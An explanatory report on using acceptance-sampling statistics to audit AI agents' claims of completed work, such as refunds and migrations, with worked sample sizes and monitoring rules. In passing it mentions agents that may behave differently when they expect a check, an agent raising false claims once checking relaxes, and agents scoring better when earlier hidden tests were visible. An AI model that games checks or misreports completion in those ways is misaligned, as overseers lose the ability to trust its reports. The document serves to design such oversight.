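Open-source software gives a useful view of current practice because its reviews are public. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests (proposed code changes) that AI agents had written for popular projects. Of these, 61.4% had no recorded review, 22.7% had reviews only from other AI agents, and the remaining 15.9% showed some human involvement. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) reports that 1,501 of 6,819 accepted agent-written changes (22%) had review comments.

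The 61.4% figure isn't good evidence that people neglect agents' work in particular. When Duma and colleagues looked only at projects with changes from both agents and humans, 28.9% of the agents' changes had no recorded review, compared with 34.5% of the humans'. Maintainers may also read and approve a change without leaving a comment. Since nobody chose the reviewed changes at random, the operator can't use them to estimate how many of the others are wrong.

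Developers of agents seem to put more effort into controlling actions than into testing for failures. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) examined 157 open-source agent projects. More than 90% had controls such as requiring a person's approval for risky actions, but tests for failures across several steps of tool use were rare. Approval comes before the action, so it can't confirm, for example, that a refund arrived.

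### Drawing the sample and preserving the evidence

The company should draw its sample only after the agents have made their final claims. If it chose tasks in advance, even extra logging might reveal the choice, and agents may work differently when they expect a check. Checking every twentieth claim has a similar weakness if the agents can see the ticket numbers. The PCAOB allows auditors to take every hundredth item from a random starting point, but the invoices they sample already exist, so the pattern can't affect what is in them.

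A simple method is to wait until the week's batch closes, give each claim a random number, sort by that number and take as many from the top as the plan requires. The company should save the list and the random number generator's seed (the starting value that determines its output), so anyone can repeat the draw and confirm nobody swapped out an awkward claim. It should choose the seed after the batch closes, so nobody can predict which claims will be selected.

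The reviewer needs to see the evidence as it was when the criteria applied. A database changes every day, and an agent may keep working on the same files. The company has to preserve evidence for every claim until the sample is drawn, because any claim could be selected. For a migration, this may mean keeping the old database for another week. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, recommend logging the agent's instructions, actions and final result, along with the grader's input, scoring rules and decision. A second reviewer can then tell whether the agent or the check was at fault.

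Checks can also contaminate later work. In the first run of an experiment in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), researchers graded a coding agent by adding hidden tests to its workspace, and the tests stayed there while the agent worked on later requests. In the second run, they saved a snapshot of the agent's work before adding any tests and graded a throwaway copy. The two models with clean data from both runs did 4 to 5 percentage points better when the earlier tests were visible.

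### Claims that nobody can check

If the records for a sampled claim are missing, replacing it with another claim could hide a failure, because missing records may be more common where the work went wrong. When auditors test whether a company follows its own controls, the PCAOB tells them that an item they can't examine ordinarily counts as a deviation. When they test the amounts in an account, they can leave such items unexamined as long as their conclusion would hold even if every one of them were wrong. Otherwise, they should look for other evidence. In both cases they have to consider why the records are missing, since the reason may point to fraud.

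Suppose a reviewer draws 100 refunds, finds 4 false and can't check 3. The false-completion rate in the sample is then between 4% and 7%. Dropping the three would give 4.1%, but that assumes they are false as often as the rest. The company should count the three unchecked refunds as false when it decides whether to accept the batch, and give the whole range when it estimates the rate. When 57 calls produced no verdict, Meyer and colleagues likewise counted them as failures, which lowered the overall success rate from 64.2% to 63.1%.

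### One refund claim, from criterion to verdict

Suppose a customer returns headphones and asks for $180 back. When the company set up its refund agent, it wrote down three criteria, all of which must hold:

1. Within 24 hours of the claim, the payment processor's record shows exactly one successful refund, for the right amount, to the original card.
2. The company's policy allowed the refund.
3. The agent changed nothing else in the customer's account.

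On Tuesday the agent tells the customer that it has refunded $180, and closes the ticket. The log records this message and the payment subagent's report, "refund issued". On Wednesday, 24 hours after the claim, the company's software saves a copy of the processor's record. On Friday the customer complains that no money has arrived, and a clerk pays the $180 by hand to a new card.

The batch closes on Sunday night, and on Monday the draw selects this claim. The reviewer opens Wednesday's copy and finds that the processor rejected the refund because the original card had expired. The claim fails the first criterion, so the reviewer records a false completion. A reviewer who looked only at Monday's live records would have seen $180 paid to the customer and might have passed the claim.

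The transcript shows that the payment tool returned "request accepted", which the subagent reported as "refund issued". The agents submitted the request, so this was an honest error and not an overclaim. The company can prevent it from recurring by making the tool report whether the payment went through. The reviewer counts one false completion, because the company samples refunds and not the subagents' reports. The clerk's payment reduces the company's loss but doesn't change the verdict, because the refund had failed when the 24 hours ran out.

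## Choosing a sample size to accept or reject a batch

Before checking starts, the company has to decide how many refunds to check and how many false claims it will tolerate, just as it sets its completion criteria in advance.

### Single sampling plans

A single sampling plan consists of two numbers, n and c. A reviewer checks n randomly drawn claims. The company accepts the batch if c or fewer of them are false, and otherwise rejects it.

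A company can't usefully return 2,500 refunds to an agent the way a manufacturer can return a rejected delivery to its supplier. Dodge and Romig built their tables around a rule that suits agents better, in which somebody inspects the rest of a rejected batch and corrects every defect.

The company accepts the batch if the sample contains any number of false claims from 0 to c, so the probability of acceptance is a sum of binomial terms:

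P(accept) = Σ (k = 0 to c) C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

Here p is again the false-completion rate, and C(n, k) means n! / (k! (n − k)!). A graph of this probability against p is the plan's operating characteristic curve. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* gives the curve for 52 checks with up to 3 defects allowed. The chance of acceptance is 99.8% for a batch with 1% defective, 74% at 5% and 22% at 10%. Only checking the whole batch would give a sharp cut-off between good and bad batches.

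If D of the batch's N claims are false and the reviewer never checks a claim twice, the exact (hypergeometric) formula is:

P(accept) = Σ (k = 0 to c) C(D, k) × C(N − D, n − k) / C(N, n)

The numerator counts the samples with k false and n − k true claims, and the denominator counts all possible samples. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual rule of thumb that the binomial version is good enough when the sample is less than a tenth of the batch. Above that, using it tends to require more checks than necessary.

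### Two points that fix the plan

A sample can mislead the company into rejecting a good batch or accepting a bad one. To control both risks, the company picks two points on the curve:

- At the acceptable rate, the probability of rejection should be at most α. Manufacturers call this the producer's risk.
- At the unacceptable rate, the probability of acceptance should be at most β, the consumer's risk.

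The textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives 5% for α and 10% for β as the standard values. It adds that a buyer may want a lower β if defects are costly.

Take a month's 2,500 refunds as one batch. Suppose the company sets the unacceptable rate at 2%, which would mean 50 false refunds and a $10,000 loss, and wants at most a 5% risk of accepting such a batch. The simplest plan has c = 0, so that one false claim is enough for rejection. The chance that n checks all come out clean is 0.98^n, and the company needs this to be 5% or less:

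n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.98) = 148.3

It therefore checks 149 refunds, or 144 by the finite-batch formula.

A zero-acceptance plan like this needs the smallest sample for a given β, but it also rejects many good batches. Suppose the agents' false-completion rate is only 0.2%. A sample of 149 will still contain at least one false refund 26% of the time, because 1 − 0.998^149 = 0.26. About one month in four, the company would have to spend $35,000 checking the other 2,351 refunds to find a handful of failures worth $200 each.

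It can reduce these false alarms by allowing a few false claims and checking more refunds. Every plan in this table has a 5% risk of accepting a batch at 2%:

| False claims allowed (c) | Checks (n) | Chance of rejection at 0.2% | At 0.5% | At 1% | Average checks a month at 0.2%, with rejected batches checked in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 149 | 26% | 53% | 78% | 755 |
| 1 | 236 | 8% | 33% | 68% | 421 |
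| 2 | 313 | 3% | 21% | 61% | 369 |
| 3 | 386 | 1% | 13% | 54% | 403 |

The last column is n + P(reject) × (N − n). The plan with the smallest sample requires the most checks on average, and c = 2 requires the fewest. Dodge and Romig found the same pattern for lots of 1,000 with a normal defect rate of 0.45%. With no defects allowed, the sample was only 75 but the average total was 340. With two allowed, the sample was 170 and the average total fell to 205. With six allowed, almost no lots were rejected, but the sample alone was 325.

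The finite-batch formula would cut the 386 checks in the last row to about 370. The reduction is bigger than for c = 0 because the sample is a larger share of the batch (15%).

If the company also sets an acceptable rate, a short search finds the plan. Klie and colleagues describe the steps. Starting from c = 0, find the smallest n that meets the limit on β and the largest n that meets the limit on α. If the smallest is no bigger than the largest, use it. If not, raise c by one and try again. With an acceptable rate of 0.2% and an α of 5%, the search goes as follows:

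- For c = 0, the company needs at least 149 checks to catch bad batches but can make at most 25 without rejecting too many good ones.
- For c = 1, it needs at least 236 and can make at most 178.
- For c = 2, it needs at least 313 and can make at most about 409, so it checks 313.

The required sample grows quickly as the acceptable and unacceptable error rates get closer together. In an example from *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a buyer receives 500 parts and sets the acceptable rate at 5%. The buyer has to inspect 51 parts if the unacceptable rate is 15%, and 226, nearly half the delivery, if it is 8%.

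### Why "check 10% of everything" fails

Many companies would rather check a fixed percentage of every batch than calculate n. Suppose the company checks 10% and accepts the batch if the sample is clean. A batch of 100 with a 2% rate of false claims contains two, and the chance that ten checks miss both is (90/100) × (89/99), or 81%. In a batch of 2,500 at the same rate, the chance that 250 checks miss all 50 false claims is about 0.5%. The rule gives little protection in the small batch and requires 106 more checks than necessary in the large one.

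According to *Statistical Quality Control*, a textbook, such rules were common in industry before modern sampling plans, because people assumed that sampling the same percentage of every lot gave the same protection. In its example, a producer whose goods are 4% defective would get 81% of its lots past a 10% sample if each lot contained 50 items, but fewer than 2% if each contained 1,000. The producer would have a strong motive to ship in lots of 50. A team that runs agents could make its results look better in the same way, by grouping its work into daily batches instead of monthly ones.

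As in Bowles's example of 77 items, protection depends on the number of checks and very little on the size of the batch, so a small batch needs a larger share of its claims checked. If the company closes its refund batches weekly, each has about 580 claims and needs about 130 checks with c = 0, or about 560 checks a month, compared with 144 for a single monthly batch. But the company finds a bad week sooner and has fewer refunds to go through after a rejection.

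### How many false completions get through

If the company corrects everything it finds, it can calculate the average share of false completions that remain after checking. Manufacturers call this share the average outgoing quality (AOQ), even though a higher figure is worse.

A rejected batch ends up with no false completions, because somebody has checked all of it. In an accepted batch, the n sampled claims are now correct, but the other N − n still contain p(N − n) false ones on average. Since the company accepts batches with probability P(accept), the average share left over is:

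AOQ = P(accept) × p × (N − n) / N

For the refund plan with 313 checks and c = 2, this gives 0.17% when the agents' false-completion rate is 0.2%. The figure peaks at 0.38% when the rate is about 0.7%, and falls to 0.09% when the rate is 2%. Few false claims remain at low rates because there were few to begin with, and few remain at high rates because the company rejects most batches and cleans them up. More remain at rates in between, where batches contain more false claims than at low rates but still often pass.

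The peak is called the average outgoing quality limit. However badly the agents perform, this plan leaves a long-run average of no more than about 10 false refunds in 2,500, though a single accepted batch can contain more. The limit also relies on Dodge and Romig's stated assumption that inspection never misses a defect.

Dodge and Romig published one set of tables for this limit and another for the unacceptable rate. They recommended using the limit for goods that end up mixed together in a storeroom, and the unacceptable rate where each lot matters on its own. By that reasoning, the limit suits refunds, where the company cares about the monthly total, while a plan based on the unacceptable rate suits a batch of migrations for one large client. Both types of table are still in use in a standard from the American standards body ASTM (2009).

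None of these plans saves much if the agents usually perform badly. At the 4% rate assumed for refunds earlier, the company would reject practically every batch and check all 2,500 refunds, spending $37,500 a month to prevent $20,000 in losses. Dodge and Romig advise studying past results first, to see whether the product is good enough for sampling to be worthwhile. They also thought the cost of repeated rejections was useful, because it gave factories a reason to find and fix the underlying problem. At 4%, the company should probably repair the refund agent before adopting this plan.

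### Double plans

The first hundred or so checks often make it fairly clear whether a batch is good or bad. A double sampling plan lets the company stop there, and requires a second sample only if the first is inconclusive.

For the refunds, the company could use this double plan:

1. Check 175 refunds. Accept the batch if none is false, and reject it if three or more are.
2. If one or two are false, check another 175. Accept the batch if the two samples together contain no more than two false refunds.

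This plan has a 4.8% chance of accepting a batch with a false-refund rate of 2% and a 3% chance of rejecting one with a rate of 0.2%, about the same as the single plan with 313 checks. The average number of checks is the size of the first sample plus the size of the second times the chance of needing it. At a rate of 0.2%, the first sample contains one or two false refunds 29% of the time, so the average is 175 + 0.29 × 175, or 226. The average peaks at about 278, at the in-between rates where a second sample is most likely. In a month that needs the second sample, though, the company has to make 350 checks.

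Dodge and Romig put the usual saving from double plans at 10% to 50%, with the largest savings for large lots and low defect rates. They warned that the extra handling often cancels out the saving. They also noticed that people like double plans, apparently because a doubtful lot gets a second chance. However, the double plans that Klie and colleagues calculated typically needed at least as many checks as single ones, unless the reviewer stopped as soon as there were too many errors to accept the batch. They considered only plans with two samples of equal size, which may not be the most efficient choice.

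A standard from ISO (2017) recommends double plans when inspection is expensive, a delay does no harm and the unacceptable rate is many times the acceptable one. Refund checks fit this description because each costs $15 and a reviewer can start the second sample the same afternoon. But if testing a migration takes two days, the second sample could delay the decision by two days.

### Wald's sequential test

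A reviewer can also decide after each check whether to accept the batch, reject it, or keep checking. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, set out the standard way to do this. After each check, the reviewer calculates how many times more probable the results so far would be at the unacceptable rate than at the acceptable one. The company rejects the batch if this ratio gets high enough and accepts it if the ratio gets low enough.

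For the refunds, the two rates are 2% and 0.2%. The ratio starts at 1. Each true claim multiplies it by 0.98/0.998, or 0.982, and each false claim multiplies it by 0.02/0.002, or 10. RAC, a reliability centre of the US Defense Department, gives the usual approximations for the stopping points:

- Reject when the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α, which is 0.95/0.05 = 19.
- Accept when it falls to β/(1 − α), which is 0.05/0.95 = 0.053.

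Suppose the first 59 refunds are all sound. The ratio has fallen to 0.34. The 60th refund is false, which raises the ratio to 3.4. The next 24 are sound and bring it down to 2.2, but the 85th is false and raises it to 22, so the company rejects the batch after 85 checks. It would have accepted the batch at check 290 if the 60th refund had been the only false one, and at check 162 if none had been false.

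The company can work out the rejection rules in advance instead of calculating the ratio each time. It rejects the batch if a second false refund turns up by check 93 or a third turns up by check 220.

For these refunds, the test needs about 205 checks on average when the rate is 0.2% and about 120 when it is 2%, compared with 313 for the single plan. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with the same error risks needs fewer checks on average at either of the two rates this test is designed to tell apart.

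At rates between those two, the test can take many checks. With two false refunds far enough apart, the company could not accept the batch until check 417. Klie and colleagues recommend stopping at the sample size of the single plan and applying that plan's rule. The refund reviewer would stop at 313 checks and accept the batch if no more than two refunds were false.

The reviewer should check claims in the order they were randomly drawn. BSI's *Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes* assumes that failures occur independently, but an agent's failures may come in clusters, for instance when a payment service goes down for an hour. A reviewer who worked through the log from the beginning could hit such a cluster early and reject an otherwise sound batch.

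Early stopping also distorts the estimated rate. The reviewer who stopped at check 85 had found two false refunds, a rate of 2.4%, but stopped because the second had just appeared. Klie and colleagues follow textbook advice to finish the first sample of a double plan regardless of the results, so that the company gets at least a rough estimate.

Developers have started to use Wald's test on agents. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, used it to decide whether an agent had got worse after a change to its model or instructions. The test cut the number of trial runs by 78%. Those runs repeated chosen test scenarios, so the figure doesn't show how much checking the test would save on agents' claims to have completed live tasks.

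### A trial on annotated data

Klie and colleagues tried acceptance sampling on a problem similar to checking completion claims. People who build machine learning datasets pay annotators to label thousands of texts or images, then pay experts to check some of the labels, and they usually guess how many to check. The researchers compared the three types of plan with the usual alternative, which is to check enough labels to estimate the error rate within a chosen margin.

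Their stricter setting had an acceptable error rate of 1%, an unacceptable rate of 3%, an α of 1% and a β of 10%. The confidence interval had to be accurate to within one percentage point. They then simulated 1,000 inspections each of CoNLL 2003, a dataset of sentences with the names marked, and IMDB, a dataset of film reviews labeled as positive or negative. Other researchers had already counted the errors in both datasets.

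| Method | Average checks, CoNLL 2003 (6.4% wrong) | Average checks, IMDB (2.0% wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence interval, planned for a 1% error rate | 803 | 992 |
| Single plan | 585 | 682 |
| Double plan, stopped early where possible | 361 | 683 |
| Sequential test, with a cap | 92 | 462 |

The sequential test did very well on CoNLL 2003 because its 6.4% error rate is far above the unacceptable 3%, so errors accumulated quickly. IMDB was harder because its error rate falls between the acceptable and unacceptable limits. The simulated inspections of IMDB reached no consistent verdict, as should happen when a batch is neither clearly good nor clearly bad.

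Klie and colleagues conclude that acceptance sampling can reduce the number of checks by up to 50% with the same statistical guarantees. It does save checks, but the guarantees are not quite the same, because only the confidence interval estimates how many labels are wrong. The saving also depends on the settings. With looser targets, the single plan needed 305 checks for IMDB, more than the 260 needed for the confidence interval. A sequential test is meant to need fewer checks than a single plan, but without a cap it needed 620, about twice as many. The researchers say the methods should still be tried in live annotation projects.

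The results suggest that the refund company should use a capped sequential test when it only has to decide whether to accept a batch. If it also needs to know how much money it is losing, it will want a full, fixed-size sample.

### Common misreadings

The acceptable rate is the defect rate at which a batch should pass without trouble, but much worse batches can pass too. People often mistake it for a ceiling on what can pass. The wording encourages this, and *Attribute Sampling Plans* describes it as the agreed maximum proportion of defective parts in a lot. For a batch of 2,500 and an acceptable rate of 1.5%, the American civilian successor to Military Standard 105 normally requires 125 checks and allows five defects. Under that plan, a batch with 5% false claims would pass about 40% of the time. The standard partly makes up for this with rules that tighten inspection after repeated rejections,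 so a company that uses one row of the table without those rules gets less protection than the full standard provides.

A 5% risk of accepting a bad batch is the chance that a bad batch will be accepted, which differs from the chance that an accepted batch is bad. If every batch of refunds had a 2% rate of false claims, the company would accept 5% of them, and all of those would be bad. Klie and colleagues make a similar mistake when they write that an accepted batch has an error rate below the acceptable rate with probability β. To calculate the chance that an accepted batch is bad, the company would have to know how common bad batches are. If one batch in five had a 2% rate and the rest had a 0.2% rate, about 1.3% of the batches accepted under the 313-check plan would be bad.

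*Statistical Quality Control* attributes the popularity of zero-acceptance plans to the illusion that a perfect sample means a perfect batch. If 0.5% of the 2,500 refunds were false, the batch would contain 12 or 13 false ones, and a sample of 149 would miss all of them 47% of the time.

Another mistake is to expect sampling to separate good batches from bad ones when the batches hardly differ. The same textbook describes a factory where 4% of the goods are defective and an inspector checks 5 items from each lot of 50. The factory rejects 18.5% of the lots, and 3.6% of the items in the accepted lots are defective. This small improvement comes only from the five items the inspector found to be good, because the other 45 are still 4% defective on average. Likewise, if the company's refund agent fails at a steady rate, accepted batches will be hardly better than rejected ones were before anyone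 corrected them. Acceptance sampling is most useful when quality varies between batches, such as when a software update ruins one week's work.

A manager whose batch has failed may ask for a fresh sample in case the first was unlucky. A double sampling plan accounts for a second sample in its calculations and counts the false claims from both. If the manager instead discards the first 149 results and accepts the batch when another 149 contain no false claims, the chance of accepting a batch with 2% false claims rises from 5% to nearly 10%.

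## Adjusting checks over time and responding to failures

Agents make claims all day, so a fault can begin in the middle of a batch. If an update breaks the refund agent on the second of the month and the company draws one sample a month, the failures may continue for four weeks before anyone checks. In 1943 Harold Dodge proposed a plan that works without batches and adjusts the amount of checking as results come in.

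### Dodge's continuous plan

The plan has two settings, a run length i and a fraction f. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, sets out the steps:

1. Check every claim until i in a row are true.
2. Then check only a fraction f of the claims.
3. At the first false claim, correct it and return to step 1.

In step 2 the company can give each claim the same chance f of being checked, or pick one at random from each group of 1/f claims.

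If each claim is false with probability p, independently of the others, a spell of full checking lasts (1 − (1 − p)^i) / (p(1 − p)^i) claims on average, and a spell of sampling lasts 1/(fp). The company checks everything in the first kind of spell and a fraction f in the second, so the average share checked is:

f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − p)^i)

The share of claims that remain false is p times the share left unchecked. With i = 50 and f = 10%, the plan performs as follows:

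| Agents' false-completion rate | Average share checked | False completions left uncorrected, as a share of all claims |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 11% | 0.18% |
| 1% | 16% | 0.84% |
| 2% | 23% | 1.5% |
| 4% | 46% | 2.2% |
| 8% | 88% | 1.0% |

The last column peaks at about 2.2%, when the agents' false-claim rate is near 4%. At that rate, the company checks an average of 168 refunds before it gets 50 true ones in a row, then samples from about 250 more before it finds another false one. In a month, it would spend about $17,300 on checks and correct 46 of 100 false refunds. Those 46 are worth $9,200, so at 4% it is better to repair the agent, as with the batch plans.

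A limit of 2.2% is looser than the 0.38% of the earlier plan, which used 313 checks a month. To match that 0.38% while still sampling one refund in ten, the company would need a run length of about 290. If 0.2% of refunds were false, it would then check about 410 a month, compared with an average of 369 under the batch plan.

The extra checks give the company an earlier warning. Suppose 10% of refunds suddenly start to fail while it is checking one in ten. It will find the first failure after 100 refunds on average, or a little over a day's work. It checks refunds at least 24 hours after the claim, so it will learn of the failure at least a day late. When it returns to checking every refund, it should also check those made in the meantime.

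Each false completion has a one-in-ten chance of being checked, so the company misses an average of nine before it catches the first one, however high the new rate is. Nine false refunds cost $1,800 and nine failed migrations cost $45,000, so the company should check a much larger fraction of migrations.

The 2.2% limit assumes a steady failure rate. Lieberman (1953) proved in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan* that the plan guarantees a higher limit without that assumption. Hryniewicz gives it as (1 − f)/(1 + if), which is 15% for these settings. To reach it, an agent would have to make only true claims during full checking and only false ones during sampling. The company would check 50 true claims, miss nine false ones on average and catch the next, leaving nine false claims uncorrected in every 60. Critics call these conditions hardly realistic, although an agent that makes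 more false claims once checking is relaxed would be a milder case.

A more common complaint is that one false claim is enough to bring back full checking. In a later version of the plan, the company keeps sampling after a false claim and returns to full checking only if it finds another within the next 50 or so checks. If 0.2% of claims about refunds are false, only about one false claim in ten leads to full checking. This version responds more slowly to a sudden rise in false claims, so a further version also checks the next four claims in a row after a false one. Those four checks will find another false claim 94% of the time if half of all claims are false, but only 34% of the time if 10% are.

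Plans of this type have also worked on clerical tasks, which are more like record updates than factory goods are. Girshick (1954), in *A Sequential Inspection Plan for Quality Control*, designed one for the US Census Bureau, where staff punched trade data onto cards. Checkers examined one random card from each group of 20 until they had found 16 errors. If that took at least 400 checks, they moved to one card in 50. If it took only 300, they examined all 2,000 cards in the next 100 groups, then continued at one in 20. The plan keeps the long-run error rate at or below 3.8% whether or not the work is steady, but it reacts slowly. Checking one in 20 of the company's 9,000 monthly record updates would mean 450 checks a month, so if 4% of updates were false, finding 16 errors would take most of a month.

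### Switching rules for batches

A company that prefers batches can still adjust its checking from one batch to the next. The last version of Military Standard 105, the Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), has three levels of inspection and starts at normal:

| Change | Condition |
|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | Two rejections within five or fewer consecutive batches |
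| Tightened to normal | Five acceptances in a row |
| Normal to reduced | Ten acceptances in a row, few enough defects in those samples, and steady production |
| Reduced to normal | One rejection, irregular production, or another good reason |
| Stop accepting batches on samples | Five rejections under tightened inspection |

Only a batch's first inspection counts, so a supplier can't improve its record by resubmitting rejected goods. Tightened inspection usually keeps the same sample size and allows fewer defects.

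In *An Analysis of the Long Range Operating Characteristics of the MIL-STD-105D Sampling Scheme*, Brown and Rutemiller calculated the long-run effect of the previous version's rules, which differed slightly on when to stop. For a batch of 2,500 and an acceptable defect rate of 0.4%, the normal plan is 125 checks with one defect allowed. Used alone, this plan would accept 91% of batches at the acceptable rate and 56% of batches at three times that rate. With switching, the figures fall to 86% and 23%. The rules therefore reduce acceptance far more for bad suppliers than for good ones, though Japanese manufacturers in particular complained that they were too severe on acceptable goods. The calculation assumes that after each stop, somebody inspects the next ten batches in full.

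The company would need weekly batches to use these rules, since five monthly batches take five months. It would also need a plan that seldom rejects good batches. A plan that makes 130 checks a week and allows no false claims rejects 23% of batches when the true rate of false claims is only 0.2%. The chance of at least two rejections in any five weeks would then be 32%, and the company would often tighten its checks for no reason. With a plan that rejects 3% of good batches, that chance is below 1%.

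### Skipping whole batches

Some plans let inspectors skip entire batches after a run of good results. Dodge introduced this method in 1955, according to *Skip-Lot Sampling* (1990). The inspector samples every batch until a set number in a row have passed, then samples each later batch with probability f. After a failure, the inspector goes back to sampling every batch. The ISO version (2007) is meant for suppliers with high-quality products and effective controls of their own.

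Boarnet and Powell (2025), in *Confidence-Based Skip-Lot Sampling*, simulated such plans for US Army ammunition. The most lenient plan tested only one batch in ten after six good batches. When quality was steady and acceptable, there were no bad batches to miss, and the plan cut testing by 87%. When quality was acceptable on average but varied erratically, the plan accepted 80% of the bad batches, compared with 30% when inspectors tested every batch. Skipping therefore works only if the quality of recent batches reliably predicts the quality of the next one.

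For agents, checking a few claims from every batch usually makes more sense than skipping whole batches. Suppose 10% of refunds start to fail. Under the continuous plan with f = 10%, the company misses nine false refunds on average before it catches one. If it instead skips nine weekly batches in ten, it misses nine whole batches on average before it checks one, and those batches contain about 520 false refunds worth $104,000.

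### When to reset earned trust

A clean record is evidence about the agent that produced it. Bhardwaj defines an agent by its instructions, its tools, its language model and the program that coordinates its steps. After a change to any of these, the old record is evidence about a different agent. In Bhardwaj's illustration, a support agent routes 93% of tickets correctly on Monday. By Wednesday, the provider has updated the model without notice and accuracy has fallen to 71%. The team finds out from customers' complaints.

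The company should therefore return to full checking, or to normal inspection with its count of good batches back at zero, whenever it changes:

- the model, including its version and settings
- the agent's instructions
- the tools, or the services behind them
- the mix of tasks

The mix of tasks affects the false-completion rate even if the agent stays the same. Suppose the agent falsely reports completing 0.5% of simple refunds and 6% of refunds on orders with several items. If the harder refunds rise from 10% to 40% of the total, perhaps after a sale, the overall false-completion rate rises from 1.05% to 2.7%. The company can avoid some resets by keeping a separate record for each type of refund.

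With a run length of 50, if 0.2% of refund claims are false, full checking after a reset ends after 53 refunds on average, which takes less than a day and costs about $800. But such a short run is weak evidence, because an agent with a 4% false-completion rate has a 13% chance of making its first 50 claims without a false one. With a run length of 290, full checking would last nearly five days after each reset, and a team that edits its instructions every week would spend most of its time in full checking.

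Tests before release can reduce the risk but can't replace the reset. Bhardwaj calculates that detecting a fall of ten percentage points in a scenario's success rate takes about 100 trials. A rise in false refunds from 0.2% to 2% is a much smaller change, but it would cost the company $9,000 a month.

Nobody can reset the record after a change they don't know about. Boarnet and Powell partly address this by gradually giving old results less weight. In their model, each new batch reduces the weight of past evidence by a fifth, so while batches go unchecked, confidence falls and the chance of a test rises. When quality drifted over time, the cautious setting cut testing by 23% and raised the share of bad batches accepted only from 16.2% to 16.7%. But when quality was erratic, it accepted 71% of bad batches.

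### Looking at results as they arrive

A company that checks refunds every day will want to look at the running total every day, but repeated looks raise the risk of a false alarm in an ordinary statistical test. A 5% risk applies only to a single look at a sample whose size was planned in advance. If someone looks five times at even intervals and acts on the first significant result, the risk is about 14%. With ten looks it is about 19%, and with unlimited looks a false alarm is eventually certain.

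The sequential test for a single batch avoids the problem because its stopping points already allow for a look after every check. Anytime-valid tests extend this idea to monitoring that has no planned end. Suppose the company wants an alarm if more than 2% of refunds are false, and suspects that the true rate may be 6%. It starts with a score of 1, like a gambler's stake:

- Each false refund multiplies the score by 0.06/0.02, or 3.
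- Each true refund multiplies it by 0.94/0.98, or 0.96.
- The company raises the alarm if the score reaches 20.

If the fourth false refund turns up at check 44, the score is 15. If the fifth turns up at check 60, the score rises to 25 and the company acts. As long as the rate stays at or below 2%, the score doesn't rise on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. This holds however often the company looks and whenever it decides to stop. However, the test needs stronger evidence at any given moment than one planned for a single look. If the rate is 6%, the alarm takes about 130 checks on average.

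A long run of true claims also makes a later breakdown slower to detect. After 200 true refunds in a row, the score has fallen to 0.0002, so if the agent then breaks, the company will need many more failures to bring it back up. One solution is to divide the stake in advance among many possible starting dates, so that part of it is still in reserve when the agent breaks.

In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) applied these methods to a harder problem, in which the auditor also uses earlier results to choose what to check next. They test two opposing claims: that the system performs well enough in every group that makes up at least 5% of its work, and that the auditor's search will eventually find a group where it doesn't. The audit ends when the score against either claim reaches 20. The score against the second claim starts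 only after a set number of checks, usually 40, because the researchers proved that no test can usefully reject that claim earlier.

Their first experiment used 448 graduate-level science questions and a simulated system that was weak in chemistry. They set its chemistry accuracy between 25% and 77%, depending on the scenario and the difficulty of the question, and set the required accuracy at 85%. They ran each method 100 times with at most 250 checks. Auditors that learned as they went found the weakness far more often than those with a fixed plan. The best version of the test spread its stake over possible starting points and adjusted its bets to the failures seen so far. An auditor who knew the location of the weakness in advance needed only 15 to 25 checks.

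The second experiment used a real system that extracts information about patients' housing, drug use and other circumstances from hospital notes. People had already labeled 81 notes in 28 categories. The system matched their labels 88% of the time overall, but only 58% in its worst category. The learning auditor concentrated on the weak categories without being told which they were, and the version of the test that had done best on the science questions did best again.

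The company shouldn't expect to need so few checks for refunds, because the weak groups in the first experiment failed on at least 23% of questions and the company wants to detect failure rates of a few percent. A passed audit shows only that one auditor's search found nothing, and audits that used the fixed plans often passed the system that was weak in chemistry. The company still needs its random sample to estimate the overall rate.

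### Responding to a false completion

When a reviewer finds a refund that the agent falsely reported as issued, paying that customer fixes only one case. If the company checks 5% of refunds, each false one in the sample represents about 20 in the batch, so on average 19 other customers are still waiting for their money. Whatever caused the failure will also cause more false reports until it is fixed.

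The Department of Defense has a stricter rule for samples drawn while a batch is still in production. If the sample contains too many defects, the inspector rejects everything made so far. The manufacturer then finds the cause, corrects it and starts a new batch.

When an agent makes a false claim, the first step is to limit the damage. In the earlier headphones case, the payment processor rejected a refund because the customer's card had expired, but the agent reported it as paid. The company should have a person handle refunds to expired cards until the problem is fixed, and pause any work that relies on the suspect claims. It should also copy the records before anyone corrects them.

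Next, the company looks for related failures. In this case, one search of the processor's records will list every rejected refund. When a fault leaves no such trace, as many don't, the company has to check claims that share something with the known failure, such as the tool, the subagent or the version of the instructions.

How far back the company should look depends on when the fault began. If it changed its payment tool on the third of the month and the logs show that the old tool reported rejections correctly, it can stop at that date. Otherwise it has to work back to the last time it has good evidence that the fault was absent. The last sampled refund that passed is not enough, because if a fault affects 10% of refunds, nine checks in ten will pass while it is active. The last period when the company checked every refund is much better evidence, since with such a fault 50 success claims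 in a row would all be true only 0.5% of the time.

A look-back is also possible only if the records still exist. If the company checks one in ten refunds, a fault that affects 1% of all refunds will go unnoticed for 12 days on average, and for more than 36 days about one time in 20. The company should therefore keep its records for well over a month.

*Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control* (Derman, Johns and Lieberman, 1959) describes a plan in which an inspector who finds a defective item in the sample also examines the rest of its group. With i = 50 and groups of ten, this lowers the worst-case share of uncorrected false completions from 15% to about 8%. It hardly helps when claims are false at a steady rate of 4%, because the neighbours of a false claim are then no more likely to be false than any others. The refunds made just before and after a failure are worth checking if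 an outage may have caused it, but not if the cause was an expired card, which doesn't make other customers' refunds more likely to fail.

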